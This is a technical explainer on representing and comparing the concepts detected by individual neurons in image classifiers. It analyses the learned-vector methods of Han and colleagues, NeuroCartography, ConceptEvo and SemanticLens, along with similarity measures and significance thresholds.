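$$L_{emb}=-\frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{1}{C}\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j} p(j\mid i)\,\log q(j\mid i)$$

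The sum runs over all pairs, including each neuron paired with itself. Han and colleagues trained in batches of 64 images for 100 epochs (passes through the dataset).

### Which vectors minimise the loss

The targets change from image to image, but a neuron has only one semantic vector for all of them. For a single neuron $i$, averaging the cross-entropy over the images therefore leaves $q$ as it is and replaces $p$ with its average $\bar p$:

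$$-\sum_j \bar p(j\mid i)\log q(j\mid i) \;=\; H(\bar p_i) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p_i \,\|\, q_i)$$

The entropy $H$ depends only on the activations, so training can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how far apart two sets of weights are, is never negative and reaches 0 only if $q$ equals $\bar p$. The ideal semantic vectors are therefore those whose cosines, after the softmax, reproduce the averaged targets. A vector's cosine with itself is always 1, which makes it possible to solve for the other cosines:

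$$\cos(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{s}_j)=1+\ln\frac{\bar p(j\mid i)}{\bar p(i\mid i)}$$

If there were only one image, the right-hand side would equal the cosine of the two maps. Over many images, it is a kind of average that gives more weight to higher values. Suppose two neurons have identical maps on half of the images and non-overlapping maps on the other half, and neither neuron's maps overlap with those of the other 510 neurons in the layer. The plain average of their cosines is 0.5, while the formula gives 0.62.

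The result differs from the cosine of two long response vectors because the loss of Han and colleagues weights every image equally, while the cosine of the long vectors gives more weight to images with strong activations. Suppose that on one image, neurons A and B both have an activation of 10 in the same cell, and on another, A has an activation of 0.1 in one cell and B has 0.1 in a different cell. Their response vectors have a cosine of more than 0.999, but the loss uses a separate cosine for each image, 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Since a neuron responds strongly to only a small share of images, its learned vector may depend mostly on weak activations. Han and colleagues don't say how they treat a map that is all zeros, for which the cosine is undefined.

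The loss depends only on the angles between the semantic vectors. Rotating all the vectors of a layer together leaves these angles unchanged, so the rotated vectors have the same loss but different numbers. No single number in a neuron's vector therefore has meaning on its own. The vector's length has no meaning either, because the cosine ignores it. Two training runs on the same network could produce vectors that look unrelated but have the same similarities to one another.

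The formula also sums only over pairs within the same layer. It doesn't align vectors from different layers or networks, so cosines between them are meaningless. Response vectors are better for such comparisons because their entries always refer to the same images.

At most 16 vectors in 16 dimensions can all be at right angles to each other, so if a layer detects dozens of unrelated things, some of their vectors must have nonzero cosines. For 512 neurons, the typical cosine between two different vectors (the root mean square) is at least about 0.25. Many pairs would have cosines of that size, positive or negative, even if no two neurons in the layer had anything in common, so a cosine of 0.25 is no evidence that two neurons are related.

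### Targets that are almost flat

Activation maps usually contain no negative numbers, so the cosines between them lie between 0 and 1. The softmax turns a cosine of 0 into $e^0 = 1$ and a cosine of 1 into $e^1 \approx 2.72$, then divides by the total. A perfect duplicate therefore gets only about 2.72 times the weight of a neuron with no overlap.

In a layer with 512 neurons, the differences are very small. A neuron's target weight on itself is highest if its map overlaps with none of the other 511, and even then it is only

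$$\frac{e}{e+511}\approx 0.53\%$$

If all neurons were identical, each weight would be 1/512, or about 0.20%. More than 99% of the weight always goes to other neurons, including unrelated ones.

The loss has a correspondingly narrow range. In a layer where no two maps overlap, semantic vectors with exactly the right cosines would have a cross-entropy of 6.236. If all 512 vectors were the same, losing all of the layer's structure, the cross-entropy would be 6.238. With groups of ten identical neurons, the gap is still only 0.018. The loss curve can therefore seem to have levelled off while the vectors are still far from the best ones.

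The flat targets don't change which vectors would be ideal, but they matter because 16 dimensions are too few to match every target exactly. A small error in the cosine of a duplicate pair adds at most about 2.7 times as much to the loss as the same error for an unrelated pair, and there are usually far more unrelated pairs. Much of the training therefore goes toward keeping unrelated neurons apart, although most users want to know which neurons are closest.

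The usual fix is a temperature, a small number that divides the cosines before the softmax. With a temperature of 0.1, the highest possible self-weight rises from 0.5% to almost 98%, and errors for close neighbours are penalised much more heavily. The temperature also changes what the vectors mean. The two neurons that agree on half of the images would get an ideal cosine of 0.89 instead of 0.62, because the images they agree on now count for more.

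Han and colleagues mention no temperature. Their preprint still has placeholders in its acknowledgements ("A, B, and C" and a grant from "XYZ"), so their code may have used a temperature that the text leaves out. They show images in which neurons with similar vectors have similar maps, but the loss trains the vectors to match the maps in this way. The images therefore confirm that the training worked to some extent, but not that the neurons share a meaning.

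### Learning from shared top images

Comparing every pair of maps gets expensive as the number of neurons grows. A layer of 512 neurons has about 131,000 pairs, but 5,000 neurons have 12.5 million, and each pair needs a new comparison for every image. Park, Das and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroCartography*, avoid this by looking only at which images excite a neuron most and comparing only a sample of pairs. Their method covers all the main layers of InceptionV1 at once and works as follows:

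1. For every neuron, find the 200 ImageNet images with the highest maximum in its activation map.
2. For every image, list the neurons that have it among their top 200.
3. Shuffle each list and pair every neuron with the next one on the list.
4. Give every neuron a random vector, then adjust the vectors so that paired neurons move together and randomly chosen neurons move apart.

A list of five neurons gives four pairs instead of the possible ten, so the number of pairs grows linearly with the number of neurons rather than quadratically. Neurons that are never paired can still end up close together, because if A is paired with B and B with C, training pulls A and C towards the same place.

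The shuffling also gives images that excite few neurons more influence on any one pair than images that excite many, although Park and colleagues don't mention this. In a shuffled list of $n$ neurons, two particular neurons are adjacent with probability $2/n$, so each pair has a 50% chance of selection if four neurons share an image, but a 2% chance if 100 do. The weighting is sensible, since sharing a cluttered street scene is weaker evidence of a relation than sharing a close-up.

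The objective to minimise is

$$J=\sum_{(i,j)\in D}\Bigl(-\log\sigma(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot \mathbf{v}_j)+\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl[-\log(1-\sigma(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot \mathbf{v}_m))-\log(1-\sigma(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot \mathbf{v}_m))\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the collection of sampled pairs, and $\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j$ is the inner product of two neurons' vectors. The sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts the inner product into a number between 0 and 1. The first term is small if the paired neurons have a large inner product. The other terms involve $M$ negative samples, which are neurons picked at random from the same layer. These terms are small if the inner products with the negative samples are strongly negative. Park and colleagues use ten negative samples per pair.

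They introduce negative samples to speed up training, but more basically, the objective needs them to keep the vectors informative about the neurons. Without negative samples, the easiest way to minimise $J$ would be to make every vector long and point them all in the same direction.

With both kinds of pair, each inner product has a definite target. If two neurons occur $P$ times as a sampled pair and $Q$ times as a negative pair, their part of the objective is $-P\log\sigma(s) - Q\log(1-\sigma(s))$, where $s$ is their inner product. This is lowest when $\sigma(s) = P/(P+Q)$, or

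$$s=\ln\frac{P}{Q}$$

Two neurons that were paired 20 times and picked as negatives 5 times should have an inner product of ln 4, or about 1.4. With 2 pairings and 5 negatives, it should be about −0.9. The vectors can only approximate these targets, because each neuron's vector has to fit all its pairs. The training aims to give two neurons a high inner product when they share top images more often than random sampling would predict. As with the vectors of Han and colleagues, rotating all the vectors together leaves the inner products unchanged, so the individual numbers in a vector have no meaning.

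Choosing negatives at random causes some errors. If a tenth of a layer responds to dogs, ten random negatives for a dog neuron will include at least one other dog neuron 65% of the time, and training will push the two apart. For neurons that share many images, the pairings usually outweigh this push, but the vectors for a very common concept will be more spread out than those for a rare one. Park and colleagues warn that too many negatives can add noise.

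*Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents ConceptEvo, a system that tracks how neurons change during training. Its first step uses nearly the same method. It takes 10 top images per neuron instead of 200 and 3 negative samples per pair instead of 10, and the vectors have 30 dimensions. It repeats the shuffling several times so that each list yields different pairs. A later step also calculates vectors for the images, so that neurons from other networks can be placed in the same space.

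ConceptEvo chose these settings after trying 5 to 30 top images, 5 to 100 dimensions and 0 to 5 negatives, to balance coherent neighbourhoods against speed. Ten images is a small number, however, because ConceptEvo uses a random tenth of ImageNet, with about 130 images per class. Suppose two neurons respond equally well to all 130 images of one dog breed, and chance decides which ten rank highest. The neurons would share no top images 44% of the time, despite having the same meaning, and their vectors could then move closer only through other neurons. With NeuroCartography's 200 top images out of about 1,300 per class, the same two neurons would share about 31 images on average.

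Learning the vectors takes little time compared with running the images through the network. On a machine with eight graphics processors, NeuroCartography took about five hours to calculate the activation maps for 1.2 million images. It did this twice, once to find the top images and once for the clustering described below. Each of the other steps took less than an hour. ConceptEvo's first step, with 120,000 images, took less than 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

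### When related neurons are not alike

NeuroCartography's vectors are meant to show which concepts go together, so a "dog face" neuron should be near a "dog tail" neuron because faces and tails often appear in the same photographs. The method can't distinguish such a pair from two neurons that both detect faces, because it records only that an image activated both neurons, not which part of the image did. In one of the paper's examples, a "dog face" neuron has neighbours that respond to furry bodies and furry heads. These groupings are useful for finding all the neurons in a network that relate to dogs, but removing the neighbours as duplicates would remove neurons that detect different things.

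The opposite case is a concept that appears in all kinds of pictures. A few of InceptionV1's neurons detect watermarks, which can lie on top of a car, a dog or a pineapple. These neurons share top images with each other but not consistently with any other group, so they form a small cluster far from everything else. Their position reflects how watermarks are distributed over the photographs. Their distance from neurons that detect printed text doesn't mean that watermarks look unlike printed text.

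To find neurons that detect the same thing, NeuroCartography uses a separate two-stage clustering method within each layer. The first stage compares the neurons' sets of top images by Jaccard similarity, which is IoU applied to sets of images instead of areas. Two neurons with 200 top images each, 50 of them shared, have a similarity of 50/350, or 0.14. To avoid comparing all pairs, the method uses hashing, which gives each set a random code so that the probability of two sets getting the same code equals their similarity. It repeats this to produce 2,000 batches of three codes for each set, and puts two neurons in the same preliminary group if all three codes match in at least one batch. At these settings, neurons that share 50 images are grouped together more than 99% of the time, those that share 20 about 25% of the time, and those that share 10 about 3% of the time.

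Neurons for cars and neurons for roads may still be in the same preliminary group. The second stage compares their activation maps on up to 100 of the group's top images. It marks every cell with an activation above zero and calculates the IoU between the two neurons' marked cells. A car and the road beneath it occupy different cells, so this stage should separate their neurons.

This step also uses hashing, with stricter settings. On a single image, two neurons match with a probability of 99% if their active areas overlap by 90%, 51% if they overlap by 80%, and only 9% if they overlap by 70%. However, a match on one image is enough to group them, and any activation above zero counts as active. The method might therefore group a wheel neuron with a car-door neuron if both are faintly active throughout a photograph in which a car fills the frame. Raising the activation threshold or requiring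 matches on several images would reduce such errors.

The spatial test can also separate neurons that a person would group together. NeuroCartography found several neurons that detect curves, each at a different orientation. They shared enough top images to pass the first stage, but the second stage separated them because the different parts of a curved outline lie in different places. Someone looking for redundant neurons would treat these as different, but someone describing what the layer does would group them all as curve detectors.

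Two neurons that are active in the same place don't necessarily have the same meaning. A neuron for fur and a neuron for dogs may be active in the same cells of nearly every dog photograph. Distinguishing them requires images that show one without the other, such as a fur coat or a hairless dog.

Sometimes the network itself has merged two concepts. Bykov and colleagues found that the output neuron for "Siberian husky" in a ResNet-18 activated most strongly for pictures of dog sleds with several dogs, and also strongly for images with snow in the background. If this neuron's vector is close to that of a snow neuron, the reason could be only that huskies are often photographed in snow, or it could be that the husky neuron partly detects snow. The similarity alone can't distinguish these explanations, but testing the neuron on pictures of snow without dogs would. A builder who treats every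 such case as an artefact could miss a real flaw in the network.

More recent methods often avoid using co-activation to measure how similar neurons are. *NeurFlow* (2025) sorts each neuron's preferred visual features into semantic groups, then clusters the neurons by these groups. Dreyer and colleagues crop each of a neuron's top images to the part that matters for its activation, so a face neuron and a tail neuron have different crops even if their top images are the same.

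*NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses words instead. Its neurons come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations using a larger number of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Another model gives each neuron a short label based on the image patches that activate it most, and the researchers cluster the neurons by the text vectors of these labels. Two of the groups are "Human" and "Apparel". People and clothes appear together in many photographs, so a method based on shared images would probably place these groups close together. The labels separate them, but a neuron with a vague or wrong label ends up in the wrong group. The words "dog face" and "dog tail" are also fairly close in meaning, so text vectors don't necessarily solve that problem.

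The table compares the activation-based methods. All of them require running the probe images through the network first. The cost column excludes that run, except for ConceptEvo, whose time covers the whole first step.

| Method | Data needed | Cost | What nearness means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses at every position (Raghu and colleagues) | Unlabelled images | No training; about 24 GB for 512 neurons with 14-by-14 maps and 60,000 images | Active in the same places of the same images |
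| One maximum per image (Lu and Perer) | Unlabelled images | No training; about 0.12 GB for the same case | Active on the same images, anywhere in them |
| Average map per class (Krug and colleagues) | Images sorted into classes or other groups | No training; size depends on the number of classes | Active in the same places for the same classes, on average |
| Learned 16-number vectors (Han and colleagues) | Unlabelled images | 100 epochs of training; compares all pairs in a layer for every image | Similar maps, with each image counting equally; valid only within one layer |
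| NeuroCartography, vectors | Unlabelled images, ideally many | Less than an hour of training; grows in proportion to the number of neurons | Share top images, directly or through other neurons |
| NeuroCartography, clusters | The same images | A second pass of about five hours to compare maps | Share top images and are active in the same places; gives groups, not distances |
| ConceptEvo, first step | Unlabelled images (120,000 in the original) | Less than 30 minutes in total | Share some of their ten top images, directly or through other neurons |

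## Building the vector from a neuron's most activating images

Several methods represent what a neuron detects using the images that activate it most. They collect these images, crop each one to the part that activates the neuron, turn each crop into a vector with a second network, called the encoder, and average the vectors. Because the result describes images rather than activations, it can be used to compare neurons from any layer or network, as long as the encoder stays the same.

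Dreyer and colleagues developed this method most fully in SemanticLens. They posted a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed article on 14 August 2025, according to Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin research institute that developed SemanticLens.

### From images to a vector

For a convolutional network, SemanticLens works as follows:

1. Run a dataset through the network, average each neuron's activation map, and keep the images with the highest averages, usually 30 per neuron.
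2. For each of these images, calculate a heatmap of how much every pixel contributed to the strongest cell in the neuron's map. The method for this, Concept Relevance Propagation, starts from that cell and passes its activation backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels.
3. Blur the heatmap and crop the image so that it includes every pixel with at least 1% of the highest value.
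4. Encode each crop with a model of the CLIP type. For networks trained on ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues use a small one called Mobile-CLIP.
5. Average the vectors of the crops.

With $E_k$ for the set of crops of neuron $k$, and $F(x)$ for the encoder's vector of crop $x$, the semantic vector is

$$\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k=\frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x\in E_k}F(x)$$

The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, so the encoder has to process 61,440 crops. This takes more work than recording activations, but no one has to annotate anything or train a new model.

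Some background usually remains because the crops are rectangles and the 1% threshold is low. Dreyer and colleagues darken the irrelevant pixels when they show crops to people, but not when they give them to the encoder, which may never have been trained on images with blacked-out areas. The first two steps are also slightly mismatched, because images are selected by their average activation over all positions, while the crop depends on the single strongest position. For a neuron that responds to crowds, the selected images would show crowds, but a tight crop might contain only one or two people.

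Averaging is meant to remove the leftover background. Suppose each crop's vector is the sum of two parts of equal length, one for the neuron's concept and one for a background unrelated to the concept and to the other backgrounds. A single crop then has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept. The backgrounds partly cancel in the average, so the cosine rises to 0.91 with 5 crops and 0.98 with 30. Going from 30 to 50 crops adds less than 0.01. However, averaging only reduces backgrounds that vary. If 18 of a cow neuron's 30 crops contain grass, 60% of the grass part stays in the vector, and adding more images in the same proportion doesn't reduce it.

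The average also contains a clue about its own quality. If the builder scales every crop's vector to length 1 first, the average will be long when the crops agree and short when they point in different directions. Dreyer and colleagues use this to calculate what they call clarity, the mean cosine between all pairs of crops. For $m$ crops whose average has length $r$, it equals

$$\frac{m r^2-1}{m-1}$$

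With 30 crops, an average vector of length 0.8 gives a clarity of 0.63, and one of length 0.5 gives 0.22. Cosine similarity between neurons ignores length, so a vector with low clarity can look as trustworthy as one with high clarity. It therefore makes sense to store the clarity with each vector.

### How many images are enough

Dreyer and colleagues state that vectors built from 30 images have converged in all their ImageNet experiments. The experiment they cite for this measures how good the neurons' labels are, not whether the vectors stop changing. They labelled each neuron with the word whose text vector was closest to its semantic vector. They then generated 40 pictures of every candidate word with an image generator and checked how strongly each neuron responded to the pictures of its own word. The score is 1 if those pictures have the highest average activation of any word's pictures,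 and 0 if they have the lowest.

They varied the number of top images from 5 to 50. For two ResNets, the score rose steeply up to about 15 images, levelled off at around 20, and fell slightly towards 50. For two VGG networks, they write in the caption of their plot that the score falls steadily from its peak at 5 images, but in the text that it is fairly stable with their recommended settings and declines only if the images are ranked by the maximum of the activation map instead of its average.

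So 30 images is a reasonable default for a ResNet trained on ImageNet, and it's worth trying fewer for a VGG. A more direct check would be to split a neuron's images randomly into two halves, build a vector from each, and calculate the cosine similarity between them. If it is low, the vector depends on which images happened to be included.

The right number of images also depends on the size of the dataset. Thirty images are 0.06% of the 50,000 that Dreyer and colleagues used for ImageNet. For a network that classifies skin lesions, they had only 2,533 test images, so they took 20 per neuron. That is 0.8% of the dataset, a share about 13 times larger. They found that the 20th image still activated the neuron at more than 40% of its highest value on average.

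Dreyer and colleagues explain the VGG results by suggesting that VGG neurons respond to more mixed sets of images, so each additional image adds noise. CLIP-Dissect has less trouble with VGG, perhaps because it weights images instead of counting each one fully or not at all. With Broden's vocabulary, its labels for a VGG-13 scored 0.54, while SemanticLens labels scored 0.39 and random labels 0.21. Dreyer and colleagues suggest using a weighted average as an improvement but leave it for future work.

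### Searching for neurons with text

CLIP-type models are trained on captioned pictures so that a picture's vector has a high cosine with the vector of its own caption and a low cosine with those of other pictures' captions. SemanticLens can therefore encode a word such as "watermark" and rank all neurons by the cosine between their vectors and the word's vector. The query can also be an image or the average of several query vectors.

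Dreyer and colleagues put the word into short templates such as "an image of a close up of watermark", since captions are rarely single words. Templates raised the average labelling score with Mobile-CLIP from 0.50 to 0.54. The drawback is that part of the text vector now stands for "an image of a close up of", which matches some neurons better than others whatever the word is. To correct for this, SemanticLens also encodes the template without a word and subtracts its cosine:

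$$a_k=\cos\bigl(F(\text{word in template}),\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k\bigr)-\cos\bigl(F(\text{empty template}),\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k\bigr)$$

Suppose neuron A has a cosine of 0.25 with "watermark" and 0.22 with the empty template, while neuron B has 0.23 and 0.15. A would rank first on the uncorrected cosines. Subtracting the empty template's cosine leaves B with 0.08 and A with only 0.03, because A was close to any text that uses the template.

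Subtracting the baseline affects how neurons rank against each other, but not which word fits a particular neuron best, because it lowers all of that neuron's word scores by the same amount. Zero is a natural cut-off. A neuron that scores below 0 for every word on the list fits all of them worse than it fits the wordless baseline, and someone should look at its images. Dreyer and colleagues set the cut-off a little higher, at 0.025 in one analysis and 0.01 in another, and don't explain either value.

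They tried the search on ResNet50v2, a ResNet-50 trained for 600 epochs rather than the 90 used for an older version. The query "person" led to a neuron for hijabs and one for dark skin. The dark-skin neuron was relevant when the network recognised steel drums, which is a warning sign of bias. "Watermark" led to neurons that respond to text printed over photographs. Earlier researchers had found such neurons more or less by chance, so being able to look for them on purpose is an advance. The search also found neurons for "bioluminescence". The queries "dog snout", "cat snout" and "animal snout" gave different results.

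A search always returns a top result, even if no neuron detects the concept, so the score and the images have to be checked to see whether the match is real. Dreyer and colleagues searched for a list of concepts related to oxen and found neurons for water buffalo but none for the breeds Angus and Hereford. Failing to find a neuron is weaker evidence than finding one, because the network might encode a breed across several neurons, or the encoder might not have learned the breed's name.

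The results also depend on the user's choice of words. In the same analysis, three relevant neurons matched nothing on the list. Their images showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen. The preprint numbers the first of these neurons 179, but elsewhere describes neuron 179 of the same layer as a detector of long-furred animals on grass. One of the numbers may be a misprint. If not, the method gave one neuron two very different descriptions, so it is best to check the images before relying on any match.

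Text search is most useful in late layers. In the last block of ResNet50v2, labels from ImageNet's class names scored 0.75, compared with 0.06 for random labels. In the first block they scored 0.58, but random labels scored 0.48. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that the available words don't suit early layers, where neurons detect things like edges and simple textures.

### Image vectors without an outside encoder

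In ConceptEvo, Park and colleagues do something similar without CLIP. They first give each neuron of a base network a vector based on the top-activating images it shares with other neurons. They then use the images to place the neurons of other networks in the same space, which is possible because all the networks are run on the same images.

They give every image $x$ a random vector $\mathbf{v}_x$ and adjust these vectors until the average over each base neuron's top images comes close to the vector the neuron already has. With $X_n$ for the top images of neuron $n$, the quantity to minimise is

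$$J_2=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{n}\Bigl\|\frac{1}{|X_n|}\sum_{x\in X_n}\mathbf{v}_x-\mathbf{v}_n\Bigr\|^2$$

A neuron from any other network then gets the average vector of its own top images. Suppose the base network has a wheel neuron with top images 1 and 2, and a dog-face neuron with top images 3 and 4. If another network's neuron has top images 1 and 2, it gets the wheel neuron's vector. If its top images are 2 and 3, its vector is somewhere between those of the wheel and dog-face neurons. Adding another network requires only this last step, so it is practical to follow a network through training. Park and colleagues did this with a VGG-16 whose learning rate was too high, and saw its neurons quickly lose most of the concepts they had detected.

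The method has trouble with images that are not among the top images of any base neuron, because nothing in the formula affects their vectors. The base network in the main examples, VGG-19, has 5,504 convolutional neurons. With ten images each, their lists can cover at most 55,040 of the roughly 120,000 images in the sample, and they cover fewer because they overlap. Sampling only a tenth of ImageNet helps, since neurons in two networks are more likely to share top images when the pool is smaller. For neurons whose top images are all missing from the base neurons' lists, Park and colleagues find the base neurons that each missing image activates most, pair images that have such neurons in common, and pull the paired images' vectors together as they did with neurons in the first step.

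There are far more images than neurons, so many different sets of image vectors fit the base network equally well. If ten images appear only in one neuron's list, the formula fixes their average but not the individual vectors. Gradient descent moves all ten by the same amount, so their random initial differences remain. If a neuron in another network shares just one of these images, its vector will be partly random. Starting with very small random numbers would keep this effect negligible.

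ConceptEvo and SemanticLens both end by averaging vectors over a neuron's top images, but ConceptEvo uses one vector for each whole image. A car photograph therefore has the same vector whether a neuron responded to the wheel or to the road, and only the neuron's other top images can show that it responds to the wheel. The base network also limits which concepts ConceptEvo's space can represent. Park and colleagues chose a fully trained base network to cover as many concepts as possible, but a neuron for something that network never learned will still end up near whichever base neurons share its top images. SemanticLens avoids both problems by cropping the images and using an outside encoder, though all its results then depend on that encoder. It also adds text search. It showed, for example, that the older ResNet-50 uses one neuron for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a mop-like coat,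 while ResNet50v2 has a neuron specifically for the dog.

### Only the strongest responses count

If a neuron responds most strongly to dogs and somewhat less to wheels, all 30 of its top images may show dogs, and the vector will then not represent wheels at all. This is common, since people who inspect neurons by hand find many more polysemantic ones when they also consider weaker activations.

Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron's top images may not define its concept precisely, and that SemanticLens is not effective if they don't. As a remedy, they propose building vectors for the units of a sparse autoencoder instead. This helps if those units are more specific, but the vectors then no longer describe the original neurons. The weighted average they suggest for VGG networks wouldn't help either. If the weights grow with the activation, the vector depends even more on the images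 that activate the neuron most.

They go beyond the top images only for transformers, a different type of network in which neurons can have strongly negative outputs. There, they build a second vector from the images with the lowest values. For a convolutional network, a builder could similarly take a second set of images, say from the range between 30% and 60% of the highest activation. If the vectors from the two sets are similar, the top images represent the neuron fairly well. If they differ, the neuron either has another meaning or responds weakly to many different things. The clarity of the second set would help distinguish these two cases.

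### What the encoder treats as alike

Two neurons count as similar if the encoder gives similar vectors to their crops, regardless of how the network under study uses the neurons. For example, the query "Hamburg" leads to neurons for harbours and ships in ResNet50v2. Dreyer and colleagues present this as an example of a network representing an entire city. A simpler explanation is that the neurons detect docks and boats, and that Mobile-CLIP associates these with Hamburg because of the captions it learned from. ImageNet has no class for any city, so the network had little reason to learn one.

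Switching encoders changes the results noticeably. With the same neurons and settings, SemanticLens's average labelling score was 0.54 with Mobile-CLIP, 0.52 with OpenAI's original CLIP and 0.49 with a CLIP trained on the public LAION dataset. CLIP-Dissect's scores differed by only 0.01 across the same three encoders. The SemanticLens scores have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03, so the order of the encoders is uncertain. The scores also depend on how well an encoder handles the label words, so an encoder with a low score might still be good at comparing neurons.

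Written text is a harder case. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) examines neurons inside CLIP models that respond to the shapes of letters. Their top images have only the text in common, and the neurons score low on a measure that is also called clarity. Such neurons have one simple meaning, but comparing whole images would suggest that they have none. Cropping should help, because the heatmaps for these neurons fall on the text, and SemanticLens did find ResNet50v2's watermark neurons. But low clarity alone doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic.

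Dreyer and colleagues warn that an encoder may have biases and rely on false correlations. These flaws are most dangerous when the network under study shares them. Suppose an encoder that associates huskies with snow is used to check whether a classifier does the same. The crops of a snow neuron and a husky neuron would get similar vectors even if the classifier distinguished snow from huskies, and a neuron that combined the two would look coherent. Repeating the analysis with an encoder trained in a different way is a partial safeguard. DINOv2, which Dreyer and colleagues use for some comparisons, can't process text, but it learned from images without captions, so it has no associations that come only from captions.

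### Encoders for specialised images

An encoder trained on everyday photographs may give nearly the same vector to two skin lesions that a dermatologist would not confuse. Dreyer and colleagues therefore switched to WhyLesionCLIP, a CLIP model trained on skin lesions, for their medical example. They studied a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other lesions. They searched it for signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular borders and a blue-white veil, and for features that should not influence a diagnosis.

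Dreyer and colleagues found both kinds. The second kind included one neuron that responded to measurement scales, one to blue plasters and one to reddened skin. Plasters and red skin counted strongly towards "not melanoma". They then removed 40 neurons with such labels from the layer's 512, and separately retrained the network on images with artificial plasters, rulers and red tints. Both changes improved accuracy on clean images, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

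However, the pruned network remained very sensitive to the artefacts. A red tint still reduced its accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%, and only retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity. The search had identified a real problem but missed some of the neurons responsible. Some of these may respond only moderately to redness, so their top 20 images would show something else.

The experiment doesn't compare WhyLesionCLIP with a general-purpose encoder, so it is unclear how much WhyLesionCLIP contributed. Someone choosing between two encoders could build the vectors with both and ask a specialist to look at the neurons whose nearest neighbours change. For fields that have no encoder, Dreyer and colleagues suggest using the network under study to encode its own crops, though they expect a less orderly space. The vectors would then also inherit that network's confusions, which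 the analysis is often meant to find.

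## Measuring similarity and finding related neurons

Finding related neurons from their vectors requires deciding how to calculate the similarity between two vectors and how high it must be to be meaningful. Both decisions depend on the kind of vector.

### Four ways to compare two vectors

The inner product is the numerator of the cosine formula, without the division by the vectors' lengths. Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting from each vector its own average, and Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two points, so a low value means that the vectors are similar:

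$$r(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\cos(\mathbf{u}-\bar u,\;\mathbf{v}-\bar v),\qquad d(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-v_i)^2}$$

The next table applies all four to neurons A to D from the example with annotated images. A matches dogs and, less well, cats. B's scores are half of A's, C matches wheels, and D matches dogs and wheels.

| Pair | Cosine | Pearson | Euclidean distance | Inner product |
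|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.073 | 0.0106 |
| A and C | 0.08 | −0.72 | 0.195 | 0.0016 |
| A and D | 0.61 | −0.05 | 0.117 | 0.0096 |
| B and C | 0.08 | −0.72 | 0.154 | 0.0008 |
| B and D | 0.61 | −0.05 | 0.087 | 0.0048 |
| C and D | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.085 | 0.0123 |

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it treats A and B as identical. Length does affect Euclidean distance, and B is almost as near to D (0.087) as to A (0.073), although D matches wheels and A doesn't. B and D are close largely because both have low scores. Searching by inner product favours long vectors. B's inner product with A is twice its inner product with itself (0.0053), so the search would rank A above an exact copy of B.

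Inner product, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank neighbours differently only when the vectors have different lengths. If every vector has length 1, the inner product equals the cosine and the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so all three give the same ranking.

Pearson correlation ignores each vector's length and average level. The correlation between A and C is −0.72 because A scores above its average on dogs and cats, where C scores below its average, and the reverse is true for wheels. This strong negative value comes from having only four columns. If both neurons scored 0 on Broden's other 1,193 concepts, their averages would be close to 0 and the correlation would be 0.08, the same as the cosine.

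The average level matters more for vectors with one activation per image. Suppose two unrelated neurons each have a highest activation per image that averages 10, with a standard deviation of 1. Their Pearson correlation is about 0, but their cosine is 0.99 because all the numbers in both vectors are near 10. Pearson is therefore the better choice for these vectors. Vectors of AUC scores have the same problem, since a neuron scores about 0.5 on unrelated concepts. Subtracting 0.5 from every score before calculating the cosine solves it.

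Cosine is a good default for IoU rows. Keeping each row's length in a separate column makes rows that are mostly noise easy to spot. For learned vectors, the safest measure is the one they were trained to fit, which is cosine for the 16-number vectors of Han and colleagues and the inner product for NeuroCartography. Dreyer and colleagues use cosine for SemanticLens because CLIP uses it. They also compared their calculated measures, including similarity, with the judgements of more than 200 people recruited online, and report correlations above 0.74. The agreement on similarity varied with the encoder.

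### How high is high?

Whether a cosine of 0.6 is high depends on the number of dimensions. For vectors with random directions, the cosine has a standard deviation of 0.25 in 16 dimensions and 0.04 in 512. A layer has so many pairs of neurons that some would reach 0.6 by chance in 16 dimensions, but practically none would in 512.

In practice, semantic vectors often all share a component, so their directions aren't random. For example, an encoder may give all the photographs in a dataset a similar component because they are all photographs. If this shared component is as long as the part specific to each neuron, two neurons with nothing else in common have a cosine of 0.5. If the shared component's squared length is three times that of the specific part, the cosine is 0.75.

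Subtracting the layer's mean vector from every neuron's vector removes most of the shared part. Pearson correlation instead subtracts each vector's own average from its entries. The vectors need to be scaled to length 1 before the mean is calculated. With the raw scores of A to D, subtracting the mean lowers the cosine of A and B from 1.00 to 0.60, because B's dog score of 0.06 is just below the average for the four neurons, while A's is well above it. If the vectors are scaled first, A and B are identical both before and after the subtraction.

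Subtracting the mean can also remove useful information. In a network trained only to distinguish dog breeds, most neurons may respond to dogs, so "dog" is part of the mean. The remaining vectors would show how the neurons differ, which helps in looking for duplicates, but they would no longer show that most of the neurons respond to dogs.

The other check is to compare the similarity with those of random pairs. Even a layer of 512 neurons has few enough pairs to calculate every similarity and see what share exceeds the one in question. This comparison is too lenient for a neuron's nearest neighbour, because the neighbour is the most similar of 511 candidates. On average, about five of a neuron's 511 pairs will be in the top 1% of all pairs, whether or not the neurons are related.

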